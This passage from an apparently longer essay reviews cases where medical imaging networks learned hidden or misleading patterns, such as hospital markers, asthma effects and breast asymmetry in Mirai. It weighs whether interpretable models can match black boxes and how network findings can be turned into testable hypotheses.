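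The researchers also froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new last layer to predict race from the features the network had already extracted. The new layer achieved an AUROC of 0.86. This shows that the features contained information about race, but does not prove that the network used it to diagnose disease. If the network did misjudge Black patients on that basis, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays would have no way of noticing.

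### Networks that recognised the hospital

A pattern can improve a network's score even if it has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to detect pneumonia using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

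A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined. Its AUROC was lower on images from Mount Sinai alone (0.805), the NIH alone (0.733) and Indiana (0.815). The combined figure is higher than either of its parts because a model could rank many patients correctly just by recognising the hospital. AUROC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without it, and in nearly three quarters of these pairs, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861.

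A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network sorted 6,254 Mount Sinai X-rays into inpatient and emergency images without an error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images carried text showing that the scanner was portable.

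To test whether networks use such clues, the researchers built training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia but the rate differed between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC at those hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to pneumonia, the network's results improved on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but fell on X-rays from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so that fall could be due to chance. But for both unequal training sets, the gap between the two results was statistically significant.

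Rudin cites this study and says that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, or even with an explained black box. The researchers' own account only partly supports this. A heat map, which is a post-hoc explanation, led them to the metal token, but they learned about the different scanners only by looking through the images themselves. When a heat map highlights most of an image, the reader can see that something is wrong but not what it is.

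### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A misleading pattern can also be true of the patients. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But one of the readable rules that another program learned from the same records was that asthma lowered the risk of death.

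Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They explained that patients with asthma usually went straight into intensive care, where prompt treatment saved many of them. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers decided not to use it on patients, because it might have learned other such patterns that no rule had exposed.

In 2015, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, returned to its records with colleagues and trained an additive model similar to an EBM on 14,199 patients and 46 variables. The model again showed the asthma effect, along with similar effects for chest pain and heart disease, and a doctor could correct or delete each one. This readable model was no less accurate than random forests, with an AUROC of 0.858 against 0.846.

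The asthma pattern predicts deaths correctly as long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients urgently. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the prediction to decide who needs urgent treatment. Testing the model at another hospital would not have exposed this, because doctors there would also have sent asthma patients to intensive care. Someone could have found the problem in the neural network by changing "asthma" from no to yes and seeing the predicted risk of death fall, but only if they had thought to check asthma. The additive model shows a doctor all 46 effects, but the doctor still has to look at them and know enough to object.

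### Telling a discovery from an artefact

Testing a network at new hospitals can show whether it relies on clues peculiar to one hospital. The networks that recognised race passed this test, so they were not relying only on such clues. But the test doesn't reveal reliance on clues that hospitals share. Zech and colleagues mention X-rays of collapsed lungs, many of which show the tube that doctors insert as treatment. A network that learns to recognise the tube could do well at any hospital and still miss untreated patients, the ones who need a diagnosis.

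Masking part of an image can show where a pattern is. Banerjee and colleagues divided X-rays into nine squares and trained networks with one square blacked out. The AUROC for distinguishing white patients from others stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they removed. It ranged from 0.60 to 0.88 when they left only one square. They also dimmed the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density, and the AUROC for Black patients was still 0.94 or more. Networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. These results rule out a label in the corner as the explanation. The tests did not locate the pattern, which seems to be almost everywhere in the image.

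Researchers can also compare groups that match in other respects. In the race study, body mass index alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.55, and the diagnoses alone at most 0.61. The networks performed about equally well within separate bands of weight and age. Therefore, none of these factors could explain most of the result.

In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether diabetes damages men's and women's eyes differently. For their training data, they selected 2,967 photographs of damaged retinas and matched the sexes for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity. A network distinguished the sexes with an AUROC of 0.75. Its heat maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women, and the optic disc and outer blood vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women may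 be more prone to swelling at the centre and men to the growth of abnormal vessels.

That is still a hypothesis. The network may have used differences that also exist in healthy eyes. The matching was also imperfect, since patients recorded as Caucasian supplied 16% of the men's photographs but 9% of the women's. Researchers could test the idea without a network by counting how often each complication occurs in men and women.

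A pattern can pass all three tests and still come partly from the way staff produce the image. In 2024 William Lotter reported that the angle of a chest X-ray and the way its brightness was processed influenced networks' predictions of race. Correcting for these factors made diagnostic networks less likely to miss disease in some racial groups.

Once researchers know about a misleading clue, they can often remove it without making the model interpretable. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia network trained so that its predictions don't reveal whether the X-ray passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. Very ill patients often have front-to-back X-rays, because a portable machine can take them at the bedside. The network predicted better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one did. But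 somebody first had to suspect that the X-ray's direction was misleading the model, which is easier when people can see what a model uses.

### Whether a readable model can use the same pattern

Mirai is a good test of Rudin's reply that an interpretable model might use the same pattern. It is a network trained on mammograms from 56,786 patients, and it predicts breast cancer up to five years ahead. Rudin was one of the researchers who tried to replace it. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) first gave Mirai mammograms in which they had replaced one breast with a mirror image of the other. Mirai consistently predicted a low risk, even when the image contained a visible lesion, so it was evidently relying on differences between the left and right breasts.

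The team built a simpler model, also called AsymMirai, around this finding. It keeps Mirai's early layers, which convert each region of the image into a list of numbers, but discards the complicated later stage. AsymMirai compares matching regions of the two breasts, finds the window where they differ most, and averages that difference over the two standard camera angles to get the risk score. A radiologist sees a box around the tissue that produced the score.

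| Prediction period | Mirai's AUROC | AsymMirai's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 3 years | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 |

At one year, AsymMirai ranks about 50 fewer pairs of women correctly in every 1,000 than Mirai, a substantial loss for a screening programme. The correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.7, so left-right difference accounts for roughly half the variation in Mirai's predictions. Mirai may also be using other information that nobody has yet put into an interpretable form.

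AsymMirai is also only partly readable, because an uninterpretable neural network still produces the numbers it compares. The box shows where the breasts differ, but not what the network counts as a difference. The location alone can still expose some mistakes. Donnelly and colleagues describe a woman with implants, one of which was missing from one of the images. AsymMirai rated her as moderate risk because of the missing implant, and a radiologist who saw the box could have dismissed the warning. Mirai correctly rated her as low risk. In two other women who did not develop cancer, both models raised false alarms, but only AsymMirai's output showed why.

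AsymMirai's three-year AUROC was 0.92 in 183 patients for whom it had highlighted the same tissue at successive screenings. This result is promising but needs testing on new patients, because the researchers compared several definitions of "the same tissue", and only 549 of about 10,000 patients with repeated screenings met the one they reported.

Other teams have since built on the left-right pattern. *VMRA-MaR* (2025) tracks the point of greatest difference between the breasts from one screening to the next and raises the predicted risk if that point stays in place. *Mammo-FM* (2025) describes a version of AsymMirai trained partly to copy Mirai's predictions. In November 2026, *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026) reported a related sign from a network that estimates a separate age for each breast. In data from two sources, the gap between the two ages was larger in women who later developed cancer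 than in those who did not. The breast that developed cancer tended to look older than the other, although this was statistically significant in only one source. Radiologists have long compared the two breasts when reading a mammogram, so Mirai's pattern was more familiar than the model's complexity suggested.

For the retina, the readable model is further behind. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a regression that predicts sex from 42 measurements, such as the colour around the optic disc and the angles of the main blood vessels. It scored 80.4%, apparently as an AUROC, against 97% for Poplin and colleagues' network. The group's earlier regressions found that women tend to have a more oval optic disc, vessels closer to the centre of vision and a greener tint near the disc. But the regression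 was trained on 1,653 eyes and the network on almost 1.8 million photographs, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from readability and how much from the amount of data.

These cases support a weaker version of Rudin's reply. Once someone has worked out what a black box detects, an interpretable model can detect much of it too. In both cases the black box came first, and the interpretable model was less accurate.

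### Putting a network's finding into words

Researchers have tried to develop a method of using a black box to find a pattern and then stating the pattern in a form that people can test and learn. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues did this with photographs of the retina in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). They trained a network to recognise sex, then studied its heat maps and photographs they had altered to look more male or more female to the network. From these they wrote 14 hypotheses, such as "the area around the optic disc is darker in men".

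To test what the pictures suggested, the researchers measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs. Nine differed between the sexes, and five of those nine differed again in another 400 photographs. Men had a darker area around the disc, a longer network of vessels with more nodes and more branches, and more vessels in one quarter of the retina. The differences were small. Men averaged 349 nodes and women 333, for example, with so much overlap that the count is weak evidence of any one person's sex.

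The team then gave 26 ophthalmologists about 15 minutes of training. Before the training, they picked the man's retina out of a pair 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Afterwards they did so 65.9% of the time, and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs did equally well. Scores on pairs are directly comparable with AUROC. People reached about 0.66, the small network used to train them scored 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets, and Poplin and colleagues' network scored 0.97. People could use the finding, but they still lacked most of the information the best network uses to identify sex. Part of their improvement may have come from the 50 practice pairs with answers, which could have taught them features not on the list.

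The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan used a similar approach to study judges. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, published in 2024, they trained a network to predict from a defendant's police photograph alone whether a judge would jail that person before trial. The photograph accounted for up to half of the variation that their algorithms could predict. They then generated pairs of realistic faces that differed in the features that changed the prediction, and asked people to describe the difference. The two descriptions that stood out were looking well-groomed and having a fuller face, and judges were less likely to jail defendants with either trait. When other people rated real photographs for these traits, their ratings helped predict the judges' decisions.

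A lawyer can use this result to advise a client to tidy up, and a court can use it to ask whether judges should see the photograph at all. But the network learned how judges behave rather than who is dangerous, so a court that added grooming to a risk score would only automate the judges' prejudice. The two traits also explained only part of what the network had learned.

Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They looked for patterns of activity inside the network that influenced its moves but were rare in human games, and kept those that a second network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters attempted positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new positions. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The experiment had no control group and each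 player saw only a few positions, so practice may explain some of the gain. The ideas had no names, and the grandmasters learned them from examples, much as a network does. They could not have written them down as a rule for a beginner.

In early 2026, the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente applied the approach to disease markers. They examined a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood and found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. They then built a simpler classifier around fragment length and reported that it also worked in a separate group of patients. Laboratories can measure fragment length without the network, so other researchers can check this claim more easily than one based on a heat map. Doctors cannot use fragment length for diagnosis until larger studies show that it reflects the disease and not, for instance, the way a clinic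 stores its blood samples.

### Text

No readable language model is nearly as capable as the leading ones. The networks described earlier, with concept layers or very few connections, are either far less capable or readable only at the last step. The objection about hidden patterns is currently correct for answering open questions, translating and writing software, and a rule that allowed only readable models would prevent these uses.

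Many serious decisions require only simple facts from a text. A lender, for example, may just need to know whether an employer's letter says that the applicant started work less than two years ago. A language model can find the relevant passage, mark the answer on the loan scorecard and show the passage to the loan officer, who can check it in a few seconds. The applicant can also dispute the answer. The lender loses any subtler pattern in the letter, such as a phrase that correlates with default. But such a phrase could easily reflect the writer's schooling or first language, so it would need the same tests as a pattern in an X-ray before the lender relied on it.
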